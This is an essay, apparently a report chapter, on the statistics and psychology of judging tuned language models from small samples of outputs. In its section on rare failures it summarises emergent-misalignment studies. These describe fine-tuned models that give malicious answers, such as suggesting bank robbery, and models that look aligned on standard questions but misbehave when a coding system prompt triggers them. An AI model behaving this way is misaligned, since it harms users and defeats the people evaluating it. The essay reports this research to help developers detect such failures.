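Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, so it may not work for a handful of results. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the model's true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions, or a Bayesian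 interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. For six out of eight, the Wilson interval runs from about 41% to 93% and the Bayesian interval from about 40% to 93%. Both are narrower than the exact interval, which they consider too cautious, but neither rules out that the new version is worse.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives compatible advice based on separate simulations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval for simple pass-or-fail scores and warns against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the same results many times. In almost all cases, the bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than their stated coverage. On paired pass-or-fail data, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even at 100 items.

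Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and a typical side-by-side inspection would have fewer than that. Arawjo does not guarantee the methods below this cutoff, but smaller samples can still be informative. The sign test remains valid with eight pairs, though it will seldom detect anything but a very large difference.

### Prompts and repeated answers

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a sample-size formula that keeps data noise (from the choice of prompts) apart from prediction noise (from the model's own randomness). It applies when each output has a score, such as right or wrong or a mark out of ten. Both versions answer the same $n$ prompts, with $K_A$ answers per prompt from the old version and $K_B$ from the new one. To detect an average difference of $\delta$, the developer needs

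$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the versions, averaged over endless repeats of each prompt, varies from prompt to prompt. It is large when the new version is much better on some prompts and much worse on others. The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each version's score varies when it answers the same prompt repeatedly.

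Pairing reduces $\omega^2$. If the versions' underlying scores vary between prompts with standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$, and $c$ is the correlation between them, then

$$\omega^2=s_A^2+s_B^2-2c\,s_A s_B$$

and the last term is usually a real saving, because a question that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Side-by-side inspection gets this benefit automatically, which makes it better than trying the new version alone and comparing it with a memory of the old one.

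In one of Miller's examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and repeating a prompt gives the same score. This makes $\omega^2$ equal to 1/12, so detecting a difference of three points takes about 727 prompts. (Miller prints 969, which comes from using 1/9 by mistake.) If answers are instead marked right or wrong, each $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. With 198 prompts and one answer to each, the minimum detectable effect is then about 13 points. Ten answers to each prompt would lower it to about seven points, and unlimited answers to just under six.

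Ten answers per prompt also means ten times as much reading. Suppose the developer has time to read a fixed number of outputs, $T$, from each version, with $K$ answers to each of $T/K$ prompts. The variance of the average difference is then

$$\frac{K\omega^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{T}$$

which is smallest when $K$ is one. For a person reading by eye, a new prompt is always at least as informative as another answer to an old one. Repeats make sense when suitable prompts are scarce, as when the shop has only 30 real complaints on file, or when software does the scoring.

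In those cases, repeats can help a great deal, particularly when comparing two versions of the same model. Sida Wang's study of evaluation noise includes two training runs that began from the same model. On 500 programming tasks, the choice of tasks contributed about a sixth as much standard error as the model's randomness. The gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors with one prediction per task. Averaging over five successive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

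Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove randomness from a model's answers, even if it would save repeat runs. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get each question either right or wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it. The developer would also be testing a setting that customers may never see.

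The home-care scheduler shows how large this randomness can be in a live product. Keegan Wang re-ran the large model on 150 of its own recorded prompts, and it reached the same yes-or-no decision only 72.7% of the time (95% interval 65% to 79%). At that rate, a developer whose latest edit had no effect, and who compared old and new decisions on eight prompts, would see at least one difference 92% of the time and could easily credit it to the edit. The rate might differ on unfiltered traffic, because Wang had removed recorded rejections that cited no firm conflict.

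Other behaviour varies less from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether a small Llama model refuses harmful requests, running each prompt 20 times. It reports that a single run matched the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, and that three runs were enough to reach 95%.

### Failures that a short reading will miss

A regression may affect only a few answers in a hundred. If a version fails at rate $r$, the chance that $n$ independent outputs are all clean is $(1-r)^n$. Ten clean outputs therefore leave room for a true failure rate of about 26%, since a version that bad would still produce ten clean outputs 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs

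$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)}$$

which for small rates is roughly three divided by $r$.

| True failure rate | Chance that eight outputs show a failure | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | 14 |
| 5% | 34% | 59 |
| 1% | 8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 2,995 |

Seeing a failure is also easier than showing that the tuning caused it. If the old version fails 1% of the time and the new one 2%, detecting the increase with 80% power takes about 2,300 outputs from each. An increase that small could still do real harm, for example if a support assistant invents a refund policy in one more conversation out of every hundred, but nobody reading casually would get through enough outputs to establish it.

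Tuning can produce side effects of this kind far from its target. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found similar effects after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank.

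Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They collected eight answers to each of 168 prompts outside the training subject. The answers were misaligned 26.8% of the time for the medical model, 34.5% for the financial model and 27.3% for the sports model. At a rate of 27%, a reader who saw one answer to each of eight different prompts of this kind would find no misaligned answers only about 8% of the time. So reading a few outputs could well have caught this problem, provided the reader asked about something unrelated to the tuning.

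Milder tuning tends to cause failures less often. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of evidence standards in misalignment research, fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but odd material. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.52% did. At these rates, someone who read eight coherent answers would have a 62% chance of seeing no misaligned ones after the art and design training, and a 69% chance after the toilet humour training. The rates are also uncertain, because the misaligned share ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% when Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical answers with different judges and thresholds.

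Narrow fine-tuning does not always cause emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four model families tested, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the effect in GPT-4o but cites earlier work that found none in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Developers therefore can't infer from these results whether their own model has the problem.

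Reading more outputs helps only if the prompts can trigger the failure. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers appeared aligned on the standard questions, but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt set up a coding task. Someone could read 299 answers to the standard questions and reasonably conclude that such a model was safe. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that even without a hidden trigger, average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 depending on the question. The 299 in the table applies only if the outputs are a random sample of real use, and a list of prompts that came to mind seldom provides one.

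### Trying many versions and stopping at a good moment

Developers rarely test one change. Suppose they write eight variants of the prompt, compare each with the old version on five pairs, and count four wins out of five as a success. A useless variant succeeds with probability 6/32, or about 19%. The chance that at least one of eight useless variants succeeds is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{6}{32}\right)^8\approx 0.81$$

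This assumes that the eight results are independent. If every variant is compared with the same five old answers and those happen to be poor, several variants will look good together. Sharing the old answers makes it somewhat less likely that at least one variant will appear to succeed, but when one does, the developer may see several successes and find them more convincing as a result.

The best score also overestimates the winner's true win rate. If eight useless variants are judged on five pairs each, the winner will on average take about four, an apparent win rate of about 80% when the true rate is 50%. With 50 pairs each, the winner's apparent rate would be about 60%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that picking the highest score favours prompts that were lucky in the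 sample. It recommends choosing the winner on one set of examples and measuring it on another.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in a loop that resembles a developer's routine. Qwen models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small test. When the test had 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate questions. With 256 items, the gap was one to five points. Most rewrites after the first were harmful, so a loop that accepted them because of lucky scores could make the model worse while its reported score rose.

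Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the bias on average, although a single estimate was still off by about six points. Similarly, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), which examines leaderboards, reports that statistical correction of the scores reduced the inflation but left nearly tied models hard to rank.

Stopping when the result looks good is another way of selecting a lucky result. If two versions are equally good and the developer reads exactly eight pairs, the new one will lead by four or more (six wins to two, for example) about 14% of the time. If the developer instead stops as soon as the new version leads by four, and gives up after 20 pairs, the chance of a false success rises to 38%. With a limit of 50 pairs it is 58%, and with no limit the new version will eventually reach that lead. A colleague who hears only "six out of eight"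 can't tell whether the developer had planned to read eight pairs or would have kept reading at five to three.

Early stopping does less damage when the developer sets a symmetrical rule beforehand. Suppose they ship the new version once it leads by four wins and keep the old one once the new one trails by four. A new version with a true win rate of 60% will then pass 84% of the time, after about 13 pairs on average, and one with a rate of 40% will pass 16% of the time. A new version that is only as good as the old one will pass half the time. That is acceptable if the two are otherwise equal, but not if the new version costs more to run or may have broken something that the prompts don't cover.

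## What happens when large human comparisons are cut down to small samples

The sample sizes in the previous section come from formulas that need the true win rate, which a developer doesn't know. Researchers can test small samples directly using an existing comparison with hundreds or thousands of human judgements. They treat the full result as the truth, draw a small sample at random, and note whether it gives the same winner, no clear difference or the opposite winner. Repeating the draw many times shows how often a sample of that size gives the wrong result. When a dataset is too small for this, researchers can measure how much its raters and items vary, then simulate new studies with the same variation.

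This design isolates the effect of sample size. The studies were planned, the raters often didn't know which system had produced which output, and most had no stake in the result. A developer who reads the same number of outputs knowing which version is new faces the same sampling noise, plus any bias from their own expectations.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give an example in which 65% of people prefer system B to system A. A sample of 100 people has more than an 80% chance of showing a significant preference, while a sample of 25 has about a 30% chance. Small studies that do find a significant preference also overestimate its size, which is another form of the winner's curse. With 25 people, at least 18 (72%) must choose B for the result to be significant, so any significant result for B overstates the true 65%. By a binomial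 calculation, these significant results average 76%.

### Rating studies before ChatGPT

Card and colleagues also examined the human evaluations in papers from EMNLP 2019, a large conference on language processing, and found 97 experiments in which people judged competing models. Only 24% reported any significance test, while 63% put the best results in bold or marked them with a star. Bold type usually marks the highest average, but even when two systems are equally good, one will nearly always have a higher average. Card and colleagues found one power analysis among the papers, in a study that didn't compare a model with a baseline.

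Of the experiments that used rating scales, 69% tested 100 items or fewer, and the most common design collected three ratings per item. To estimate the power of that design, Card and colleagues used the variation between raters and between items in several large datasets to simulate 200 studies for each setting. With typical variation, three raters and 100 items gave adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even when they assumed low variation, detecting a difference of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale took ten or more ratings for each of the 100 items.

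These figures describe research habits from seven years ago, and the differences between current models are not the same as those between models then. But the simulations depend mostly on how much human raters disagree, and there is little reason to think raters have become more consistent.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tried to reduce that disagreement by splitting each human-written reference summary into single facts and asking raters only whether a system's summary contained each fact. They collected about 22,000 summary-level annotations of 28 summarisation systems and measured statistical power at different sample sizes. They grouped pairs of systems by their difference in ROUGE-1 recall, roughly the percentage of the reference summary's words that also appear in the system's summary. For systems one to two points apart, power was about 0.20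 with 100 samples and 0.50 with 500. Recent studies had typically used 50 to 100 samples, which was enough for a power of 0.80 only when the gap exceeded five points.

So even with a narrow, factual question, a comparison of 100 summaries would miss a gap of one to two ROUGE points about four times in five. The size of the gap is approximate because ROUGE counts matching words, while the raters counted facts.

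Liu and colleagues also found that ratings of summaries made without a reference had almost no correlation with ratings made with one. The ratings without a reference mostly followed the raters' general preferences, which favoured longer summaries. A larger sample would not solve this problem, so a full dataset is a fair standard for judging small samples of the same kind of rating, but it isn't ground truth about quality.

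### Translation systems at Microsoft

Researchers writing a paper can choose a comparison likely to show a large difference, but product teams have to evaluate whatever their engineers have built. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, studied 4,004 comparisons of machine translation (MT) systems that Microsoft Translator accumulated over two years. In each, raters scored translations from 0 to 100, giving about 600 scores per system.

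Wei and colleagues worked out a minimum detectable effect for each language pair by looking for the gap above which 95% of comparisons had been significant. For English to French it was 3.8 points, but the median gap between the systems was only 1.2. The typical gap was below the detectable one in nine of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons. Across those ten, only 288 of 1,101 comparisons were significant, or about 26%. (The table labels the second number in each row as insignificant results, but the Japanese-to-English figures make sense only if it is the total.)

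Wei and colleagues conclude that most of the comparisons were underpowered, but some of the systems may have been practically equal, with no difference to detect. Wei and colleagues also write that a comparison with a high p-value is not much better than a coin toss, which is too pessimistic for a team that only needs to pick the system more likely to be better.

Microsoft would have needed at least twice as many judgements for half of the past comparisons to reach significance reliably. Wei and colleagues considered using automatic scores to reduce the noise. But much of the noise came from the raters, so in most settings even a perfect automatic score would have helped only as much as collecting about 20% more data.

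Stopping early helped somewhat more. Wei and colleagues resampled each comparison 1,000 times under a rule that allowed three looks at the data. The rule ended a comparison if the result passed a stricter significance threshold, or if the p-value was above 0.5, because more judgements were then unlikely to settle it. The procedure planned for more judgements but often stopped early, and it matched the average power of 1,200 judgements with about 990. This reduction depends on leaving some close comparisons undecided.

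### Public votes on language models

The largest collections of human judgements about language models come from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. This is a blinded side-by-side comparison with a different prompt almost every time, so it is quite close to what a developer does when judging a tuned model by reading a few outputs.

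Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, resampled votes from the 34 pairs of models that had at least 200 votes each, excluding ties, to see how many votes it took to detect a difference. In the median pair, 82% of votes went to one model, and 26 votes were enough for 90% power. Six of the 34 pairs were split more evenly than 60 to 40, and a typical pair in that group needed about 500 votes.

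Lee writes in the abstract that most comparisons need far more judgements than researchers typically collect, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 26. The median may be so low partly because clear-cut pairs, which Lee notes tend to attract more votes, were more likely to reach the 200-vote minimum.

In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) used a larger Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes. Among the 46 models they ranked, the better model in each pair won about 64% of votes on average. That figure is probably slightly too high, because chance makes evenly matched models look unequal when a pair has few votes.

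The table shows what would happen with eight votes at each of these levels. The last two columns are binomial calculations that treat the share in the full data as the true win rate.

| Pair of models | Votes for the better model | Votes needed for 90% power | Eight votes: right, tied, wrong | Wrong after 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median pair (Lee) | 82% | 26 | 96%, 3%, 1% | Under 0.1% |
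| Closest quarter starts here (Lee) | 69% | 73 | 79%, 15%, 7% | 0.2% |
| Average (Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues) | 64% | About 140 | 68%, 20%, 12% | 1.5% |
| Closest tenth starts here (Lee) | 58% | 395 | 55%, 25%, 20% | 9% |

Eight votes are almost always enough to identify the better model when the difference is as large as in Lee's median pair. If each vote has only a 58% chance of going to the better model, the worse model wins one time in five and the two tie one time in four.

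Real early votes behaved much the same way. Among pairs that eventually had at least 200 votes, Lee found a correlation of 0.93 between the margin in the first 50 votes and the later margin. Much of that correlation comes from the wide range of margins, since a model that wins 90% of its first 50 votes is unlikely to end up level. Every pair that was closer than 60 to 40 after 50 votes was still hard to separate after 200. A small first sample can therefore be a good guide to whether a comparison is close, even when it can't settle which model is better.

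Voters also called ties more often between close models, 21% of the time in the typical close pair compared with 11% in the median pair.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested an automated procedure that draws votes one at a time and stops when the evidence for either model passes a preset threshold. For Arena pairs with at least 200 votes, different versions of the procedure agreed with the full data 92% to 95% of the time. On a second Arena dataset, in which every pair had fewer than 100 votes, agreement fell to between 85% and 87%. Some of those disagreements may not be errors in the small sample, because the full-data winner of a pair with only 80 votes may itself be wrong.

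When the leading models are very close, even tens of thousands of votes can leave first place almost undecided. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, changed which model came first in Chatbot Arena. They chose the two votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, so the result doesn't mean that losing two random votes would matter.

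### Why a ranking can use fewer votes per pair

Some large studies use about eight judgements per pair, the same number as the support developer. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music. Listeners heard the original recording and computer renderings of two transcriptions, without knowing which systems had made them, and chose the one closer to the original. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers simulated the study at several sizes, with 30 choices per participant.

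| Participants | Total choices | Chance of recovering a stable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,200 | 76% |
| 60 | 1,800 | 87% |
| 80 | 2,400 | 92% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 95% |

The study's target was 90% power, and 80 participants was the smallest sample tested that met it. "Power" here means the chance that a simulated ranking passes several stability tests, including whether the top five stay the same. It does not mean the chance of finding a significant difference between two particular systems.

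There are 276 ways to pair 24 systems, so 2,400 choices amount to fewer than nine per pair. That is enough because the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking systems from pairwise results, gives each system one strength score based on all its results, which come from about 200 choices. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, those results also help to place A above C. A developer comparing only an old and a new version has no such indirect evidence, so a judgment from eight pairs of outputs rests on those eight choices alone.

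Neighbouring systems in a stable ranking can also be very close. The scores from the real study, which had 106 participants, imply that listeners would prefer the top system to the bottom one about 98% of the time, but the second to the third only 52% of the time. Confirming that 52% win rate directly would take thousands of choices between the two systems.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found similar savings in the Arena data. A ranking based on a tenth of the votes agreed with 61.0% of preferences, compared with 62.6% for a ranking based on all the votes and 50% for a random order. Their method saved votes partly by using a sorting algorithm to choose which models to compare next, which also doesn't help when there are only two models.

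### Choosing the prompts

A developer with just two versions can still choose which prompts to compare them on. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models? (2025)* reports that a varied set of translation items gave results as good as a randomly selected set, with only 77% as many items. At that rate, eight varied prompts would be worth about ten random ones.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested selecting the prompts on which the two versions' answers had the least word overlap. This method reached a verdict with fewer votes than random selection in only 41% to 44% of trials. Two answers can share few words and still be equally good. Having a language model predict which prompts would produce a clear preference worked better, but it still beat random selection in fewer than 60% of trials.

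Lee suggests that fixed, carefully written prompts make differences easier to detect, but the evidence is mixed. Preferences varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of questions, than in Chatbot Arena. But in Lee's table, the margins between models are no larger on MT-Bench, and only 15 pairs of models had enough votes there to include.

### How large a difference tuning makes

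None of these datasets compares a model with a tuned version of itself, so a developer can't tell from them which row of the Arena table applies. A first tune may change a model so much that the gap between the two versions is larger than even the gap in the 82% row. Many of the studies above compared strong systems of similar quality, which makes small samples look less reliable than they would be after such a change.

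Later changes to a working product are probably closer to the bottom of the table. In the two tuning projects from the previous section, the home-care scheduling model won 62% of the decisive comparisons, and the redesigned computer-science tutor won exactly half. Two projects are too few to show what is typical.

Lee advises starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and using the observed margin to decide how many more to collect. In one example, a model wins 56% of 50 votes, and the formula calls for about 730 votes. But 28 wins out of 50 is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 42% to 69%. If the true rate is 69%, about 70 votes would be enough, but if it is 50%, no number of votes would be enough to show a winner. A pilot is therefore better for identifying a large difference than for deciding how many votes are needed to detect a small one.

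## Experiments on expectation, blinding and the order of reading

Many of the raters in the large comparisons had no reason to care which system won. A developer who has spent a week on a new version hopes it will win, and usually knows which answers came from it. That hope can influence which prompts they try and how they read each answer. But people also misjudge small samples when they have no stake in the result, and experiments on that error help to separate it from the effects of hope.

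### Faith in small samples

Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, gave a questionnaire to people at two psychologists' meetings, one of them for mathematical psychologists. One question described an experiment on 20 subjects that had confirmed the researcher's theory with a significant result (z = 2.23, an effect 2.23 times its standard error). Respondents had to estimate how likely it was that ten more subjects, analyzed separately, would give a significant result in a test that looks only for an effect in the same direction.

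The median answer was 85%. A much better answer is 48%, and only nine of the 84 respondents said anything between 40% and 60%. With half as many subjects, an effect of the same size gives a smaller z:

$$\frac{2.23}{\sqrt{2}}\approx 1.58$$

The test requires a z-score of 1.645. Even if the first experiment measured the effect exactly, the second has only a 47% chance of reaching significance. The chance is 48% if we allow for error in the first measurement and treat every effect size as equally likely beforehand.

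The support developer, with six wins out of eight, might expect a colleague who reads eight fresh pairs to agree. If the true win rate is 75%, the colleague has a 68% chance of also counting at least six wins. If the edit made little difference, so that the true rate is either 55% or 45%, that chance is about 18%.

Another question concerned a student who finds a surprising effect in 40 animals, repeats the experiment with 20 more, and gets a weaker result that isn't significant. The second effect was two-thirds the size of the first, which is about as good as anyone could expect from 20 animals, and chance could easily produce a difference that size. But the most popular advice, chosen by 30 respondents, was to look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups.

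A developer whose edit wins six pairs out of eight on Monday and four out of eight on Tuesday can easily look for a cause when the difference is only chance. The developer might blame the drop on Tuesday's questions, which were mostly about refunds, and edit the prompt again to fix a weakness with refunds that doesn't exist. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that experience does little to correct this error, because people who always find a cause for a changed result never notice how much results change by chance.

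Their respondents were volunteers answering hypothetical questions. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, found a similar error in experiments where participants had money at stake. Participants overestimated how often short sequences of coin flips would be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how often large samples would come out close to even.

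### Lopsided results and large samples

Griffin and Tversky (1992) proposed one explanation for both overconfidence and underconfidence in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*. Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues (2001) summarise it in *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets*: people attend too much to the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) and too little to its weight (how statistically reliable it is). In a side-by-side inspection, the strength is the win rate and the weight comes from the number of pairs. Someone who judges this way will be too confident when one model wins most of a few pairs, and not confident enough when it has a modest lead over many pairs.

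A short calculation shows how far the win rate can mislead. Suppose the new version's true win rate is either 55% or 45%, with equal probability beforehand. Each win multiplies the odds that the new version is better by 0.55/0.45, and each loss divides them by the same amount. After $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{W-L}$$

so on this assumption only the lead matters. The last column of the table instead treats every win rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely beforehand.

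| Wins and losses | Win rate | Probability that the new version is better, if the true rate is 55% or 45% | Same, if any rate was equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 2 | 75% | 69% | 91% |
| 27 to 23 | 54% | 69% | 71% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | 98% |

On either assumption, 60 to 40 is the best evidence of an improvement, but a reader who goes by the win rate will be more impressed by 6 to 2.

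### Trying what is supposed to work

In a 1960 experiment by Peter Wason, people learned that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule, and tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. A typical guess was "increasing by two". People who made this guess tried sets such as 6, 8, 10, heard each time that the set fitted, and became confident. The actual rule was that the numbers increased. Every set that goes up in twos fits that rule, so they needed to try a different kind of set, such as 2, 4, 7, to discover their mistake.

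Wason described these people as seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that these people were following a "positive test strategy", which means testing cases where they expected to find the property in question. People may do this without wanting to be proved right, and it is often a good way to find out that they are wrong.

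Suppose the shop tunes its assistant to apologise when a parcel is late, and a tenth of customers' questions are about late parcels. The developer can look for missing apologies among those questions, or for unwanted apologies among the rest. Let $z^{+}$ be the share of late-parcel questions that get no apology, and $z^{-}$ the share of other questions that get one. If the assistant apologises about as often as it should overall, in a share $p$ of all answers, Klayman and Ha's analysis gives

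$$z^{+}\approx\frac{1-p}{p}\,z^{-}$$

When $p$ is one tenth, a late-parcel question is nine times as likely to expose an error as any other question. If 18% of late-parcel questions get no apology, 2% of the others get an unwanted one. Eight late-parcel questions would then have an 80% chance of exposing at least one error, compared with 15% for eight other questions, so it is sensible here for the developer to test what the tuning was supposed to change.

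The strategy fails when the change spreads further than the developer intended. If the assistant now apologises to everyone, it will still handle every late-parcel question perfectly, so those questions won't reveal the wider change. Emergent misalignment is a more serious case of Wason's problem. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, and it gave malicious answers on other subjects. Giving it more coding tasks would mainly have confirmed that it had learned to write insecure code.

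Klayman and Ha add that the choice of test should depend on which error does more harm. With a dangerous infectious disease, it makes sense to re-examine people who seem healthy, because missing a case is worse than treating someone unnecessarily. A developer worried that an assistant will invent refund policies has a similar reason to test it on questions the tuning wasn't meant to affect.

A later version of Wason's task suggests that people can avoid the worst effects of this habit without giving it up. Instead of answering yes or no, Tweney and colleagues (1980) called sets that fitted the rule "DAX" and the rest "MED". Participants proposed even fewer sets that they expected not to fit, but they solved the problem much more often. Klayman and Ha explain that participants treated MED as a second rule and looked for examples of it. A developer could similarly hypothesize that the old version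 is better at something and look for questions where it wins.

### What software testers choose to test

Software testers also concentrate on what is supposed to work. *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) describes two experiments in which people with different levels of expertise tended to test only the functions in the program's specification. More expertise and fuller specifications reduced the tendency but didn't remove it. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, 1993) reports that tests designed to show that a program worked outnumbered tests that challenged it by about four to one. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up, and still favoured tests that the program would pass.

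Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined an earlier experiment with three replications. Testers again designed more tests that followed the specification than tests that went beyond it, and time pressure made the imbalance worse. The results differed between sites, and the researchers couldn't trace the differences to any site characteristic they had measured. Still, the effect of time pressure matters for a developer who spends 15 minutes on an inspection between two other tasks.

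The testers may have relied on the specification because it was the easiest place to get ideas for tests, rather than because they hoped the program would pass. Relying on it would be safe if it listed everything the program should and shouldn't do, but the specification for a tuned model is often a single sentence. "Answer more briefly without losing accuracy" gives testers a reason to check length and facts, but not to check whether the assistant has become rude or has stopped refusing harmful requests.

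People who write a rule for a model may still not test whether the model follows it. Most of the educators studied by Xiao and colleagues had told their chatbots not to give students direct answers, but few had tried to get a direct answer themselves. They may have assumed that a model would follow an instruction once it was in the prompt.

### Doctors who knew which treatment the patient had

The best evidence on how knowing the label affects a judgment comes from medicine. In some clinical trials, two assessors judge the same result in the same patients, but only one knows who received the new treatment. Comparing their judgments gives a fairly direct measure of observer bias, a systematic error caused by an observer's hopes or expectations.

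*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. The researchers calculated each trial's odds ratio twice, once from the blinded verdicts and once from the unblinded ones. This ratio is the odds of failure under the new treatment divided by the odds under the alternative. The unblinded odds ratio was on average 0.64 times the blinded one (95% interval 0.43 to 0.96), which exaggerates the benefit by 36%.

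The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 14.4 across the 21 trials, 15 of which leaned towards exaggeration. In some of the others, the unblinded assessors judged the new treatment more harshly than the blinded assessors did, possibly to compensate for their own hopes.

A few changed verdicts were enough to produce this bias. In the 12 trials with data on agreement, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients in each trial would have removed the difference in the estimated effect. Unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups and 35% fewer in the groups that received the new treatment. A developer could have the same bias and still agree with a blinded colleague about most answers, without noticing it.

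The same team reviewed judgments made on a scale, such as the severity of wrinkles from 0 to 5. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) combines 16 trials, with 2,854 patients in total. Blinded assessors found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and unblinded assessors found 0.23 more (interval 0.06 to 0.40). Unblinded assessors therefore exaggerated the benefit by 68%, but the interval runs from 14% to 230%.

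The second review is less conclusive than its average suggests. The largest bias came from a trial of a wrinkle filler in which the treating doctors scored patients in person and three other investigators scored photographs, so some of the disagreement may have come from using photographs. In the six trials where both assessors used the same kind of procedure, the bias was only 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero, compared with 0.30 in the ten trials where the procedures differed. Chance could explain the gap between these figures, but the six trials are the cleaner comparison, and they give weaker support for a bias.

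The wrinkle trial also shows that a reliable scale does not prevent bias. An earlier validation study had found that different assessors using the trial's scale agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87. A developer who replaces an overall impression with marks out of ten may become more consistent but remain just as biased.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial and found no significant association between involvement and bias in either review (P = 0.60 and P = 0.64). They still argue that strongly predisposed assessors are probably more biased than the average, since the average includes neutral assessors and some who overcompensate. A developer judging their own model has a large stake in the result and may be one of these predisposed assessors. The argument is plausible, and with so few trials the reviews could easily have missed a real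 association, but the data do not confirm it.

### Later reviews of the medical evidence

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014) extended the method to trials that measure the time until an event. A 2016 review, *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, gives an average ratio of 0.73 for subjective outcomes of this kind (interval 0.57 to 0.93), an exaggeration of 27%.

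That review also pooled four studies that used another method, comparing trials that had blinded their assessors with separate trials that hadn't or that didn't make this clear. They found practically no difference, with a ratio of 1.01 (interval 0.90 to 1.13). A more recent project, MetaBLIND, also compared separate trials and found no apparent exaggeration by unblinded assessors, according to the 2023 study *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*.

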